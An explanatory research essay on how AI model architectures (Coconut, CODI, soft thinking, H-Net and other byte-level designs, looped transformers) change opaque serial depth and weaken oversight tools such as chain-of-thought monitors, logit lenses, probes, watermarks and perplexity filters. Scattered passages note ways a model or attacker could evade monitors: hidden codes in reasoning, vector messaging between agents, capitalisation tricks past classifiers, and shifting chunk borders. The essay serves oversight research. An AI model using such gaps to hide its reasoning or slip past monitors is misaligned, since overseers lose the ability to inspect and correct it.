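### How depth grows in other designs

A formal measure also applies to designs nobody has built at scale. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the width (how many numbers are in a hidden state), and T is the number of tokens. The formulas give growth rates without constant factors. The last column gives a simplified count for a model with 50 layers and 1,000 tokens or reasoning steps, where each pass through a layer or move to the next position counts as one step.

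| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Longest opaque path |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a readable chain of thought | L × (log T + log D) | 50 |
| Recurrent network with readable tokens | (L + T) × log D | 1,050 |
| Continuous chain of thought | L × reasoning steps × (log T + log D) | 50,000 |
| Opaque memory kept between queries | No limit set by L, T or D | No limit |

In the transformer, an opaque path ends at the next token, so it can pass through the layers only once. The logarithms come from the sums inside each layer.

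A recurrent network carries a state from one position to the next and updates it at each position. A path of computation can therefore go through the layers and also along the whole text, one update at a time. Its length is the sum of the two, because the path can return to a lower layer only by passing through a token.

A continuous chain of thought, as in Coconut, feeds the top hidden state back in as the next input, so computation can pass through all the layers again at every reasoning step. If nobody can read the vectors in between, the sequence of computations between one readable step and the next can be as long as the number of layers multiplied by the number of reasoning steps.

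Opaque memory removes even that limit. If a model can read stored vectors, work on them and save the result, a later query can continue the computation from an earlier one, so a vector in memory may be the product of any amount of earlier computation. Notes stored as readable text don't remove the limit.

Recurrence doesn't always add much depth. Mamba normally updates a running state token by token, but Sheffield and colleagues note that an equivalent calculation can be done largely in parallel. Because depth is measured on the shallowest equivalent circuit, Mamba models are only moderately deeper than comparable transformers. DeltaNets, a related design used in the Chinese model Kimi-K3, are also only moderately deeper, though the increase is somewhat larger.

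A looped transformer that runs all its layers k times before each token has k times the depth. In one variant, depth also grows with every token. This variant shares its cache of earlier computations between loops, so the first loop at one position can use what the last loop produced at the previous position. Information can therefore return to an early stage of processing without passing through a token, so it matters what a depth figure covers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the computation graph of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth. If that refers to the work done for a single token, it would not rule out longer paths through a shared cache.

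### Who decides what counts as readable?

All of these figures depend on which nodes count as readable, which the definition leaves to the person doing the calculation. That choice can matter more than anything else about the architecture. Engels and colleagues put the bound for DiffusionGemma at 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if the information passed between its steps is readable, and far higher if it isn't.

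Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a node is readable. One is to test whether people, or models standing in for them, can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the node alone. Monitorability evaluations do this for questions such as whether a hint influenced the answer. The other, a tougher version, is to search for questions that should be answerable from the node but aren't. For example, researchers gave models tasks that they can do well only with a chain of thought, and found that the models struggled to evade a monitor while doing them. But failing to find an unanswerable question doesn't prove that none exists, and the researchers expect that a developer could train a model to hide its reasoning in ordinary-looking text.

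The other way is to ask what training rewarded the node for. If training rewarded it for imitating human writing or for looking good to human readers, it probably means what it appears to mean. Other incentives weaken that inference. The chain of thought of a reasoning model is a borderline case, since reinforcement learning also rewards it for leading to correct answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that imitation has the stronger influence in current models, but that this could change with far more reinforcement learning.

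One proposed test for doubtful cases is to paraphrase the text and check whether the model still performs as well. If the model relied only on the meaning people see, the wording shouldn't matter. The test needs care because a paraphrase can also harm performance just by being unlike the text the model is used to.

These tests leave a lot to judgement, and most need a finished model. Redwood Research published a more specific rule in September 2026, and Sheffield and colleagues later set it out in a paper. They wanted companies to be able to apply it before training, based on a model's planned design and training method. The rule supports Redwood Research's proposal that companies share evidence on how architecture affects monitorability.

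Under this rule, a node is readable only if it meets these conditions:

- It began, in pretraining, by producing material people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- Its possible outputs still come from that pretraining. Coconut's vectors and the invented tokens of abstract chain of thought both fail here.
- The developer has not changed the model to treat the outputs as another kind of data.
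- Training has not adjusted the outputs directly to make them more useful to later computation.

The third condition closes a loophole: a developer could translate each hidden state into several paragraphs, then back into a hidden state for the next step. The text between steps would serve as storage for vectors, and its apparent meaning might have little to do with what it encodes.

Backpropagation works out how to change a network's weights to improve its results. In an ordinary language model, it stops at the sampled token, so it cannot reach back from one step into the one before. If it could, it might shape whatever passes between the steps into a code that no human could read.

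The two groups disagree about some designs. One method feeds the model a blend of token embeddings, weighted by each token's probability, instead of a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call the blend readable, because it is made of tokens and the model's training hasn't changed. Under Redwood's rule, it isn't readable, because the model never received such blends in pretraining. For a chain of 1,000 blends, the depth is about 1,000 times greater if the blends count as unreadable than if they count as readable.

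Redwood calls its measure **NLS depth**, short for natural-language-rooted-node-separated depth. It also changes the gates, each of which may perform any operation on two 32-bit numbers, and limits the circuit to 10²⁶ of them. For a standard transformer, the result is approximately:

NLS depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, and length is the number of tokens in the text. A model with 60 layers and a width of 4,096 has an NLS depth of about 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920 on a text of 131,072 tokens. Doubling the length adds 60 to the depth and doubling the width adds 240, but running all the layers twice adds another 4,920.

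For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 1,976. Redwood's detailed calculation gives 1,954, less than half the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found for the same model. Most of the difference comes from Redwood's use of more powerful gates, which can do a multiplication and an addition in one step, so figures calculated under different rules can't be compared. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that a company with a secret architecture report its model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculating both the same way.

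By this measure, transformers have deepened slowly, and no open model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000. Redwood Research estimates that depth grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters. At the current pace of scaling, that means about 22 percent a year, or a doubling every three to four years. Looping a model twice would double its depth at once, and scaling up Coconut to 1,000 latent steps would multiply it by 1,000.

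### What a depth figure leaves out

NLS depth stays the same if training makes the chain of thought unintelligible. The tokens still come from the original vocabulary and began with ordinary meanings, so they count as readable even when nobody can follow them. Sheffield and colleagues accept this in exchange for a rule that can be applied before training. They considered requiring the text to remain clear, but a company might then train its models to write tidy English to get a better figure, and that text could be a less faithful record of the reasoning.

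A low figure can also fail to reflect what a model learned from another model. If a developer trained an ordinary transformer on text written by a model with much greater depth, the transformer might pick up skills it would not have developed by itself. The researchers worry most that it could learn to conceal messages in its chain of thought.

Depth also barely reflects how many models are working together. Suppose 1,000 agents already reason in vectors for long stretches but send each other messages in English. If they began to exchange vectors instead, depth might hardly change, because the agents work in parallel, but an overseer could no longer read any of the messages between them. To cover such cases, Redwood Research suggests also tracking the largest amount of computation that any group of models does without a readable step. This amount rises whenever models get larger, so it is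 useful mainly for spotting very large jumps.

Other figures are too high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers and runs a repetitive normalisation procedure twice in each one. Each run adds 100 to the depth, and together they add 12,200, by far the largest part of the total. But each run takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so hardly any reasoning could happen in it. Redwood calls this a flaw in its definition and suggests that companies explain such cases when they report a figure. Kimi-K3 is harder to classify. Its extra depth comes from a part of the network that helps process the text, and Redwood considers it somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from more layers.

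Even an accurate figure is only an upper limit on sequential computation. A developer can train a model to do several written steps in one pass, which shortens the chain of thought without changing the model's depth. Testing the model without a chain of thought would reveal the difference, but a model told to answer immediately may not do its best, and extra training to bring out its full ability may teach it something new. The tests also can't be run until the developer has already paid for the model.

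## What happens to oversight when a model works in bytes?

A byte-level model still passes its results from step to step as text, so working in bytes hardly changes how much it can compute between readable steps. The bigger change is that an overseer can no longer use the vocabulary as a dictionary of words.

### Four ways to work without a tokenizer

Designers have other reasons to drop the tokenizer besides misspellings and poorly served languages. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that a prompt ending in the middle of a word can make a token-based model continue oddly, because the tokenizer would have split the finished word in a different place. A token-based model also spends the same computation on every token, however predictable it is. Even a very large vocabulary may not help much with Chinese. *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found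 that 64 percent of the tokens Qwen3.8 uses for Chinese Wikipedia are single characters.

The simplest alternative to tokens is a plain sequence of bytes. *ByT5* (2021) processed one with a largely standard transformer. MambaByte instead uses a running state of fixed size, which works better for long sequences but has to hold everything the model retains from earlier bytes. MegaByte and similar models group bytes into chunks of fixed length, so the same word may be split differently depending on its position in the text.

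Other designs set the chunks with an outside rule. SpaceByte cuts at spaces. The Byte Latent Transformer uses a small separate model to predict each next byte and, as *KazByte* (2026) explains, starts a new chunk wherever the entropy of that prediction passes a threshold. The letter after "spide" is easy to guess, so the chunk continues, but the first letter of a new word is hard to guess and usually starts a new chunk. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* warns that the entropy rule can become unstable on very repetitive text.

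The fourth family learns where to split the byte sequence as part of its ordinary training. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) introduces the main example, H-Net.

### A few words through H-Net

Suppose H-Net is reading "spins webs is". A small network called the **encoder** processes the bytes in order and produces one vector for each. A router then compares each vector with the one before it, after multiplying both by learned weights:

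p = ½ × (1 − cosine similarity)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The model places a boundary wherever p is at least 0.5. If the similarity between two letters of "webs" is 0.8, p is 0.1 and the model places no boundary. If the similarity drops to −0.4 at the following space, p is 0.7 and the model places a boundary there.

H-Net keeps the vectors at the boundaries and drops the rest from the sequence. Since most boundaries fall on spaces, the vector at the space after "webs" has to represent the word that just ended. The shortened sequence goes to the **main network**, usually a transformer, which contains most of the model's weights. With one level of chunking, chunks average 4.5 to 5 bytes. The main network can also be another H-Net, which groups the chunks into larger ones.

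To return to single bytes, the model then repeats each chunk's result at every byte until the next boundary, blending in earlier results where the router's decision was uncertain. If p is 0.7, the blend is 70 percent the new result and 30 percent the previous blend. A small **decoder** combines the blended result with the encoder's vectors, which bypass the main network, and scores the 256 possible next bytes.

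Each byte the model writes goes back into the encoder. Nothing else returns from the main network to the encoder, so the longest opaque path is roughly the combined length of the three parts.

### Tools that read text

Chain-of-thought monitors, text classifiers and transcript audits can still work on a byte-level model because its output is still text. Zhang and colleagues converted Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, to plain bytes, and it still reasons in writing before it answers. Using that reasoning, it solved 95.4 percent of the mathematics problems in MATH-500, compared with 94.0 percent for the original. On the easier GSM8K, its score fell from 97.0 to 93.0 percent. These scores show that the written reasoning is still useful to the model, but they don't measure how well a monitor could use it.

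The conversion created new problems with the text. A Chinese character takes three bytes, and a model that samples them one at a time can produce a sequence that isn't a character. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by blocking invalid bytes. The model also repeated itself often, and their attempt to train this out is a warning for anyone who relies on chains of thought. They rewarded the shortest clean answers, which favoured answers with almost no reasoning. By the third round, repetition and other defects had nearly vanished, but 211 of 252 chains of thought were under 60 characters. They later changed the rule so that it no longer favoured answers without reasoning.

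A byte-level model can also do some work internally that a token-based model has to write out. On CUTE, a test of manipulating letters and words, the converted Qwen scored 84.0 percent without a chain of thought, compared with 75.2 percent for the original. On the letter-substitution subtask, the score rose from 37.2 to 71.2 percent. The same skill might let a model compose a simple letter code without writing out the steps, though the experiment didn't test this.

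A token-based text classifier might miss a forbidden request that a byte-level model understands if the user disguises it with random capitalisation. Hwang and colleagues randomly changed the capitalisation of a multiple-choice test. A two-level H-Net still got 44 percent right, while a token-based model trained with the same data and computation got 28 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. A classifier that also works in bytes would be a natural remedy.

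### A dictionary of single letters

The logit lens loses most of its value. A byte carries at most 8 bits, compared with about 18 for a token from a vocabulary the size of Gemma 4's. The loss of meaning is worse than these figures suggest, because most of the 18 bits identify a word or a large part of one, while the 8 bits identify a letter.

Given the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a lens on a token-based model might assign probabilities to individual words at a middle layer. A byte readout could at best add up the probabilities of words that share a first letter.

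| Token readout | Probability | Byte readout | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| spider | 50% | s | 75% |
| silk | 15% | | |
| scorpion | 10% | | |
| ant | 15% | a | 15% |
| web | 10% | w | 10% |

An overseer who sees only "s" can't tell whether it begins "spider" or "silk". If "scorpion" had scored 50 percent and "spider" 10, the byte readout would have been the same. Even the "s" is visible only if the overseer looks at the space after "is". One byte earlier, nearly every candidate starts with a space.

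If the token-based model that calculated 21, 42 and 49 at successive layers had worked in bytes, a readout would show only "2", "4" and "4", which would hide the step from 42 to 49. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) describes a model listening to someone say "pros and", where a logit lens showed "con" and "cons" in the middle layers. A byte lens would at best show "c", which fits "costs" and "criticisms" equally well.

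A real byte lens may not even find the right letter. The output weights for "s" come from training on cases where "s" is the next byte. In the spider sentence, the next visible character is "8" or "e", so the middle layers don't have to store the idea of a spider in a form those weights can detect. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that a logit lens can miss information the model relies on, even with a full vocabulary.

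The J-lens, which also looks for effects on later output, might help a little. But a state that makes "spider" more likely later would raise the scores of s, p, i, d, e and r without giving their order, and the same six letters spell "prides". Direct logit attribution and attribution graphs can still be computed, but each result would explain why the model wrote one letter, so a researcher would have to combine several to explain a word.

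### Probabilities, watermarks and replays

An overseer can still calculate how likely a byte-level model was to write a word, by multiplying the probabilities of its bytes and of the word ending there:

P(word) = P(byte 1) × P(byte 2, given byte 1) × … × P(end, given all the bytes)

Without the last factor, the figure for "spider" would include "spiders" and "spiderweb".

An auditor checking a byte-level model's probabilities against those of a token-based model would need to correct for where tokens end. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the word "Tiramisu", which Llama 3's tokenizer splits into "T", "iram" and "isu". In its simplified example, the probabilities after "iram" are 0.5 for "isu", 0.125 for "isk" and 0.125 for "is". Once the bytes "i" and "s" have appeared, dividing the remaining probability between "isu" and "isk" gives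 "u" a probability of 0.8, but this ignores the possibility that the token was simply "is". Marathe and colleagues add an end-of-token marker to the byte vocabulary, which gives "u" 0.67, "k" 0.17 and the marker 0.17, and preserves the original token probabilities exactly.

Alarms based on uncertainty need new thresholds when a model works in bytes. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares similar billion-parameter models trained on bytes and on tokens. The byte-level model gave 56.6 percent of bytes a probability above 93 percent, or less than 0.1 bits each. For the token-based model, with each token's bits spread over its bytes, the figure was 16.3 percent. The byte-level model also had about three times as many bytes above 4 bits. Averaging its figures over the spans a tokenizer would use removed most of the difference, so whole words are a better unit for an alarm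 than single bytes.

Perplexity filters have the same problem of scale. A text that averages 1 bit per byte has a perplexity of 2 per byte, but about 23 per token if tokens are 4.5 bytes long. A threshold of 50 that works for tokens would let almost anything through if a developer applied it to bytes.

Watermarks are harder to adapt. Some work by favouring half of the vocabulary at each step, which requires the model to have several suitable options. A byte-level model may have only one, such as "r" after "spide". If "r" is not in the favoured half, a weak bias has no effect and a strong one causes a spelling mistake. A developer could apply the watermark only where the next byte is uncertain, or apply it to the choice between whole words. Picking the favoured half based only on the preceding byte would also be risky, because an attacker would have only 256 possible divisions to learn.

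Resampling is less affected, since the bytes so far still determine the model's state. Bolmo, the byte-level model from Minixhofer and colleagues, complicates this slightly because it marks chunk boundaries differently when writing text than when reading a finished text. An overseer who wants an exact replay should save the boundaries along with the text.

### Where to attach a probe

Probes and sparse autoencoders can work without a vocabulary, but researchers still have to choose which hidden states to read with them. There is very little interpretability research on byte-level models, so most of what can be said about these tools is inferred from how the models are built. Wang, Luo and colleagues come closest to testing this, but they used other methods.

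Researchers asked a plain byte-level model to copy a string of English words with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, the model's attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, and it returned to the same positions while the model wrote several letters in a row. This suggests that the model had collected information about each word at the word's end, although nothing marked where the words were.

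Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether this information is enough for the model to work with, which attention patterns alone can't show. They divided the text into spans of about four bytes and, in the last 7 of the model's 28 layers, replaced the hidden states in each span with their average. Without any retraining, performance on a range of tasks stayed close to normal. Making the same change in nearly any part of the token-based model seriously hurt performance. A probe on a plain byte-level model could therefore reasonably read the ends of words or, in late layers, an average over each word. Reading every byte would give it about four times as many states, many of them from the middle of a word.

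In a model with chunks, the main network has one state per chunk, but the chunk borders can change with context. Hwang and colleagues found that H-Net sometimes merged "such as" or "the backbone" into a single chunk. A word may therefore have its own state in one sentence and share a state with other words in another. A probe trained on examples where "bomb" stands alone may do worse when the word is merged with its neighbours. A sparse autoencoder feature might respond to a word in one place and a phrase in another, which makes it harder to label.

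Chunk borders can also move during training. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking* gradually raises the target chunk size from 5 to 6.5 bytes, so a probe trained on an early checkpoint may not work on a later one. An attacker might also weaken a probe by using odd spelling or repetition to shift the borders, but this needs testing.

Probes on the main network may also miss some kinds of information, such as spelling. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) trained small models on tasks such as inserting and deleting letters. A 12-layer model with every layer working on bytes scored 94 percent, while one with 10 of its 12 layers working on words scored 0. In larger, 24-layer models, the gap was much smaller, at 97.5 percent against about 92, but it widened again when the letter tasks made up only 1 percent of the training data. Information about spelling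 seems to pass less easily through word-level layers. H-Net's direct link also lets the encoder send such details to the decoder, bypassing the main network. An overseer looking for a code hidden in the letters would therefore need probes on the small outer networks too.

### Making states readable again

The decoder of a chunked model already turns vectors into letters, so researchers could use it as a lens. They would feed a state from the main network directly to the decoder and let it generate letters until the word ended. This might give them a whole word, such as "spider", instead of only its first letter. By repeating this a hundred times with random sampling, they could estimate how likely the state is to produce "spider", "silk" or "scorpion".

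One difficulty with this method is that the decoder also receives the encoder's vectors, so a word it produces might come from the nearby letters rather than from the state under study. Researchers could check this by keeping the letters the same and swapping in a different state. States from earlier layers would also need a correction like that of the tuned lens, and the decoder would share that lens's tendency to give "eight" rather than "spider". A decoder trained to predict words that appear later in the text might do better. There don't seem to be any published tests of this method.

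A more immediate option is to study byte models that began as token models. Minixhofer and colleagues built Bolmo from Olmo 3, an open token-based model. They kept its main network and froze it during the first stage of training. They trained a new encoder so that its chunks produced nearly the same states in the main network as the old tokens, and a new decoder so that multiplying its byte probabilities gave the old token probabilities. The boundary predictor looks one byte ahead, which helps it split "flowerbed" after "flower" without splitting "flowers" there too. It matched the tokenizer's boundaries more than 99 percent of the time. In a second stage, the researchers trained the whole model together.

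Bolmo is a good setting for comparing tools because almost every chunk corresponds to a token in the original model, Olmo 3. Researchers could train a probe on Olmo 3 and run it on Bolmo, or apply the old unembedding matrix to Bolmo's chunk states. Indirect evidence suggests this could work. When Minixhofer and colleagues added to Bolmo the weight changes that had taught Olmo 3 to follow instructions, Bolmo's score on an instruction-following test rose from 31.1 to 67.4 percent, about the same as the token-based version's 66.9. The two main networks must still represent many things in similar ways. However, the method didn't work for every model they tried, so an overseer should test each probe again after a conversion.

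*Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (Bao, Leng and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate stage that is even more useful for this purpose. The model reads bytes and groups them into chunks, but it keeps the original model's output layer and still outputs tokens, so a logit lens has its full vocabulary. The converted versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B lost an average of only 1.3 and 1.7 percentage points on standard tests. The next stage replaces the output layer with a byte decoder and trains the whole model further. A developer could save the old output layer and keep using it as a lens, checking periodically whether its readings still made sense.

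The Qwen conversion offers a similar chance with plain bytes. Zhang and colleagues deleted all but 384 of the model's 248,320 vocabulary entries, kept the other weights unchanged, and then retrained the model. Their results also show how the old tools might give conflicting results. After the first stage of training, the model couldn't translate any of 12 English technical terms into Chinese, yet it could answer English questions about 11 of them. Later training restored all 12 translations. Before that, a probe might have detected one of these concepts while a lens failed to show its Chinese name.

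Oversight tools that work on converted models might not work on models trained on bytes from the start. A converted model's layers first learned to work with a vocabulary, and they may keep directions that match its words. A model that never had a vocabulary might organise the same knowledge differently, and an overseer would have no earlier token-based version to compare it with.

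## How do models reason in vectors instead of words?

People often call reasoning in vectors **neuralese**. This informal term covers designs that differ widely in how much text they leave for an overseer to read. Some remove the chain of thought altogether, while others keep it but let the model also pass information outside it.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) includes a problem small enough to follow through all of these designs. John writes 20 pages a day. How long will he take to write 3 books of 400 pages each? The table shows what the main designs feed into the model's next step and what an overseer might find in the output log.

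| Design | What goes into the next step | What the log might show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | One token's embedding | 3 × 400 = 1200; 1200 ÷ 20 = 60; answer 60 |
| Coconut | The last hidden state | Answer 60 |
| CODI | The last hidden state, adjusted by a small network | Answer 60 |
| SIM-CoT | The last hidden state, trained to encode one written step | Answer 60 |
| Soft thinking | A weighted blend of token embeddings | The likeliest token at each step, which reads like ordinary working |
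| Abstract chain of thought | One invented symbol's embedding | F C AE B; answer 60 |
| Looped transformer | One token's embedding, which then goes through the same layers many times | Ordinary working, or only the answer |
| Latent feedback | One token's embedding combined with the last hidden state | 3 × 400 = 1200; 1200 ÷ 20 = 60; answer 60 |

### Coconut: the last hidden state as the next input

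Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", skips the choice of a token while it reasons:

next input = hₜ₋₁

Here hₜ₋₁ is the last hidden state at the previous position. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced this design in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. They place a special marker after the question to switch the model to reasoning in vectors, and another to switch it back to text for the answer. They tried a classifier that decided when to switch back, but a fixed number of vectors worked about as well, so they mostly used that. With a fixed number, an overseer can't tell from the length of the reasoning whether the model found a problem hard.

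The model needs written reasoning to learn from. Hao and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small language model, on school-level word problems with written steps, and then replaced the steps with vectors one at a time. In the problem about John's books, two vectors would first replace "3 × 400 = 1200", and the model would still write "1200 ÷ 20 = 60". Later, vectors would replace both steps, and by the end of training the model used six vectors for every problem. It solved 34.1 percent of the test problems. A model trained with all its reasoning in vectors from the start solved only 14.4 percent, slightly fewer than one trained to answer without any reasoning.

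Training measures errors only in the text after the vectors. Hao and colleagues point out that a vector is therefore trained to help the model predict that text, not to summarise the step it replaced. After the question about John, the vector could encode the 1,200 pages, the 20 days each book takes, or some of both.

Some evidence suggests that Coconut's vectors hold several options at once. Hao and colleagues gave the model logic puzzles that required finding a path through a web of made-up categories, and made it switch back to words partway through. After one vector, the most likely next category had a probability of only 0.33. After two, a category on a different branch had a probability of 0.87. They compare this to a search that explores several paths before choosing one.

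But the vectors may have contributed little to solving those puzzles. Coconut scored 97.0 percent, and a version that replaced the vectors with identical, meaningless "pause" tokens scored 96.6. On the word problems, Coconut scored 34.1 percent and the pause-token version 24.1, so the information passed back in the vectors did seem to matter there.

A developer can't use Coconut in a large finished model without training the model further. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Soft Thinking* with QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The model solved none of the problems in two mathematics and programming tests and always ran until it reached the length limit. Small models usually use one table of weights for both embedding and unembedding, which keeps hidden states and embeddings in a similar form. Models with more than about 7 billion parameters usually have two separate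 tables, so their first layer can't use a hidden state as input without that further training.

### CODI and SIM-CoT: compressing written steps

CODI also feeds the last hidden state back in, after a small two-layer network has adjusted it. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, train a single model on two tasks at once. As the teacher, the model learns to write out the steps and then the answer. As the student, it produces six vectors and then the answer. Training also compares the two at the colon in "The answer is:", just before the answer appears:

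mismatch = average over all layers of |h(teacher) − h(student)|

By the time the teacher reaches the colon, its hidden states should contain what it needs from the written steps. Training adjusts the student to match them without changing the teacher's states. Shen and colleagues remove the last written step from the teacher's text because the teacher could otherwise copy 60 from "1200 ÷ 20 = 60", and its states would contain less of the reasoning. In their tests with GPT-2, keeping that step lowered accuracy from 43.7 to 31.7 percent.

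This method supervises only the end of the reasoning, so the six vectors can reach it in any way. A CODI model can still write out its steps because it learned to as the teacher, but an overseer shouldn't treat that text as a translation of the vectors. When the researchers removed the comparison at the colon, the model still wrote good chains of thought, but its accuracy when reasoning in vectors fell to 24.5 percent. It had learned to reason in words and in vectors separately, even though it used the same weights for both.

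CODI also generates its vectors without random sampling, so the same question always produces the same vectors. This makes it easy to replay the reasoning exactly, but an overseer who restarts the model halfway through to see what else it might have done will get the same remaining vectors every time.

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed *SIM-CoT*, which supervises each vector separately, after finding that Coconut could break down when they gave it more vectors. With five vectors, accuracy fell as low as 12.5 percent. The vectors had become nearly identical and drifted away from the token embeddings. When the researchers applied the unembedding matrix to them, they found mostly numbers and almost no operators. For John's problem, that would be like having 3, 400 and 20 with no record of whether to multiply or divide.

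To prevent this, Wei and colleagues add a second language model, called the decoder, during training. It receives one vector and has to write out the corresponding step:

total loss = a × (errors in the decoded steps) + b × (errors in the answer)

The weights a and b set the balance between the two. If the decoder can't get "3 × 400 = 1200" from the first vector, training changes that vector as well as the decoder. With GPT-2, this method raised Coconut's accuracy from 36.6 to 44.8 percent, so a developer might adopt it for performance alone. The finished model can run without the decoder, which Wei and colleagues discard but an overseer would want to keep.

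Even with the decoder, the overseer learns only that a vector contains the written step. A vector of several thousand numbers can hold much more than that, and the training doesn't penalise it for doing so. Experiments are needed to show how well such decoders work as monitors.

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) uses a related method that decodes the steps through the model's own unembedding matrix during training. An overseer has some reason to expect sensible results from the ordinary vocabulary readout, because training directly rewarded them.

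### Soft thinking: a blend of tokens

Soft thinking needs no training. Instead of picking one token, the model combines the embeddings of many, each weighted by its probability:

next input = Σ pᵢeᵢ

Here eᵢ is the embedding of token i and pᵢ is its probability. A model could sensibly start John's problem by multiplying 3 by 400 to get the total pages, or by dividing 400 by 20 to get the days per book. Suppose it gives "3" a probability of 0.6 and "400" a probability of 0.4. An ordinary model would pick one token and continue from there. With soft thinking, the next input is 0.6 × e("3") + 0.4 × e("400"), which keeps both options.

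*SofT-GRPO* (2025) explains that models can use these blends because they always lie within the region spanned by the token embeddings, which is familiar to the models. The blends themselves are still new to the models, which never saw them in training, and Zhang and colleagues found that models using them could start repeating themselves until they hit the length limit. To prevent this, they end the reasoning once the model has been very confident for a set number of consecutive steps.

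Zhang and colleagues make the reasoning readable by printing the most likely token at each step. For 43 × 34, this gives a clear explanation in ordinary English but leaves out the alternatives. At one point, multiplying by 4 and multiplying by 30 were both options, and the model selected 4 several steps later.

An overseer could recover everything that passed between steps by logging the alternative tokens too. Zhang and colleagues blend at most 30 tokens at a time, so a list of those tokens and their weights is a complete record of each input. Coconut's vectors needn't be blends of tokens, so it has no equivalent list.

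The printed text may also reflect more of the model's reasoning than the design suggests. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) found that models given these blends mostly follow the most probable token and make little use of the rest. But that result is for models without special training. *SofT-GRPO* uses reinforcement learning to train models to reason in blends, which could teach a model to store information in the tokens with less weight. The printed text would then be a worse guide to the model's reasoning, even if it stayed just as fluent.

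### Abstract chain of thought: symbols without meanings

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) keep the reasoning in discrete symbols but invent new ones. They add 64 symbols to the vocabulary with random embeddings, so at first these mean nothing even to the model.

The training text contains a question, followed by a written chain of thought, a string of symbols and an answer. The model can draw on the written reasoning when it processes the symbols, but when it predicts the answer, it can draw on only the question and the symbols. Anything useful in the written reasoning, such as "3 × 400 = 1200", therefore has to reach the answer through the hidden states at the symbol positions. The researchers choose the symbols at random in the first round, and the model chooses them in later rounds.

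In each round, the model also practices producing the symbols from the question alone, without the written reasoning. After three rounds, reinforcement learning rewards strings of symbols that lead to good answers. The finished model can use up to 128 symbols before it answers. One of the paper's examples shows an eight-step solution to a problem about a car journey beside a string that starts "C AE F A BB D", and both lead to 120 km. The letters are only the researchers' labels for the symbols.

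A symbol from a set of 64 carries at most 6 bits, a third of what a token from Gemma 4's vocabulary can carry. This is the narrowest channel of all the designs here, but nobody can read it. Ordinary tokens are readable because models learned them from text that people wrote, not because they are discrete.

The symbols are easier to study because an overseer can save them exactly, count them, swap one for another and compare their use across thousands of problems. Ramji and colleagues suggest that the symbols could give monitors something new to analyze, and they have run some initial tests. Shuffling the symbols lowered accuracy on the MATH-500 problems from 90.6 to 82.8 percent, so the model uses their order. They also found that a few symbols appear very often and most appear rarely, as with words in natural languages. The symbol labelled F was by far the most common, but nobody has worked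 out what it does.

Even a full translation of the symbols might miss some of the reasoning, because the model can also draw on the hidden states at earlier symbols, and those states can hold far more than 6 bits.

### Looped transformers: more layers before each token

The designs so far change what the model feeds back after each step. A looped transformer instead does more work before it writes a token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, divide the layers into three groups. An opening group turns the text into vectors e. A core group then runs repeatedly, and a closing group turns the final result into token probabilities. The core follows this rule:

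sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

R stands for the core layers and sᵢ is the state after loop i. The first state, s₀, is random. The model receives e again on every loop, which keeps the process tied to the text. The model, called Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers, with two opening layers, four core layers and two closing layers. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. During training, the number of loops varies at random around an average of 32, so that the model also works with more or fewer.

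A looped model can write an ordinary chain of thought, and everything it passes to the next position can still go through a token. But it can do more computation on John's problem before writing anything, so it might give the answer without writing out the steps. This is still mostly hypothetical for Huginn. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found little evidence of structured hidden steps, and Huginn did much better on word problems when it wrote its reasoning down.

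An overseer might be able to use the number of loops per token to find where a model did unusual amounts of hidden work, though not to learn what the work was. Geiping and colleagues let the model stop looping once its predicted probabilities had almost stopped changing. On average, it used 3.5 more loops per token on questions about moral scenarios than on high school mathematics. When they gave it an unsafe question, its states took especially long to settle at the key words.

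Each extra loop increases compute, because the model makes another full run through the repeated layers, and memory use, because a standard cache grows with every loop (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). Geiping and colleagues reduce the memory needed by letting later loops overwrite the cache entries of earlier ones.

They also found a shortcut that matters more for oversight. The model can start each token from the final state of the previous token instead of from a random state. This saves one or two loops per token and needs no retraining, but it also lets vectors pass directly from one token to the next. A developer could turn this on as a setting in a finished model, and an overseer who saw only the text could not tell.

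### Latent feedback: text with vectors alongside

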